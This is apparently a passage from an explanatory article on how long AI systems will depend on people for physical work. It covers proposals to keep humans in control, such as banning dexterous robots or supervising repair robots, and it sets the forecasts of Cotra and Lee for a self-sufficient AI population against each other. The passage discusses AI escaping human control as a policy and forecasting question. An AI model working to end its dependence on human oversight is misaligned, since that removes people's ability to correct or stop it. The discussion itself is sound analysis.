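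Governments could deliberately preserve AI's dependence on people. A reader of Understanding AI proposed banning robots with human dexterity, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another suggested allowing repair robots only under the control of an on-site operator, who might supervise up to ten. The first reader replied that inspectors could detect a dexterous hand more easily than a hidden wireless connection, and that either rule would have to apply worldwide because the rewards for breaking it would be so large. A third reader objected that Lee's proposal to keep people in charge of the physical world would sacrifice much of the economic benefit of AI. Governments would probably have to adopt such rules before many industries had reorganised around robots.

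### When machines might manage alone

Cotra and Lee have forecast how long the dependence will last. In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten, by the first quarter of 2036. She expects people to automate software and physical work in parallel while AI becomes much more intelligent in general.

In their debate later in the year, Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median was 50 years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He relied mainly on his reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, which took much longer to spread than their early performance suggested. Even with working technology, companies have to raise capital, build factories, get regulatory approval and make the machines easy to repair.

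Yamakawa's 2024 estimate of more than a century is longer still, but it came from chatbots' ratings of the technologies of the time.

Cotra and Lee disagree most about the near future. If the chance of self-sufficient AI arriving were the same every year, Cotra's forecast would imply at least 6.7 per cent a year for the next ten years, and Lee's at most about 0.5 per cent a year for the next twenty. If it has not arrived by 2036, that will be only weak evidence for Lee, since that outcome is about twice as likely on Lee's view as on Cotra's. Its arrival by then would be stronger evidence for Cotra, whose forecast makes it more than five times as likely as Lee's does.

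Progress on the abilities they think are missing could provide earlier evidence. In January Cotra gave managing a profitable vending machine as an example of something the best AI could not yet do, and blamed poor learning on the job and inflexible long-term memory. Luna's forgotten attendance policy fits that explanation. If an agent ran a shop profitably for a year without correction from its owners or staff, that would show AI was overcoming a weakness that also matters for running a supply chain.

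Such an agent would do little to answer Lee, who is more skeptical about robots' hardware than about their intelligence. He expects expanding production to take a decade or two. At that pace, robots could meet Cotra's date only if a humanoid as capable as a person existed almost immediately. For her forecast to hold, AI would therefore have to make the expansion much faster than Lee thinks possible, or find an approach that needs far fewer humanoids.
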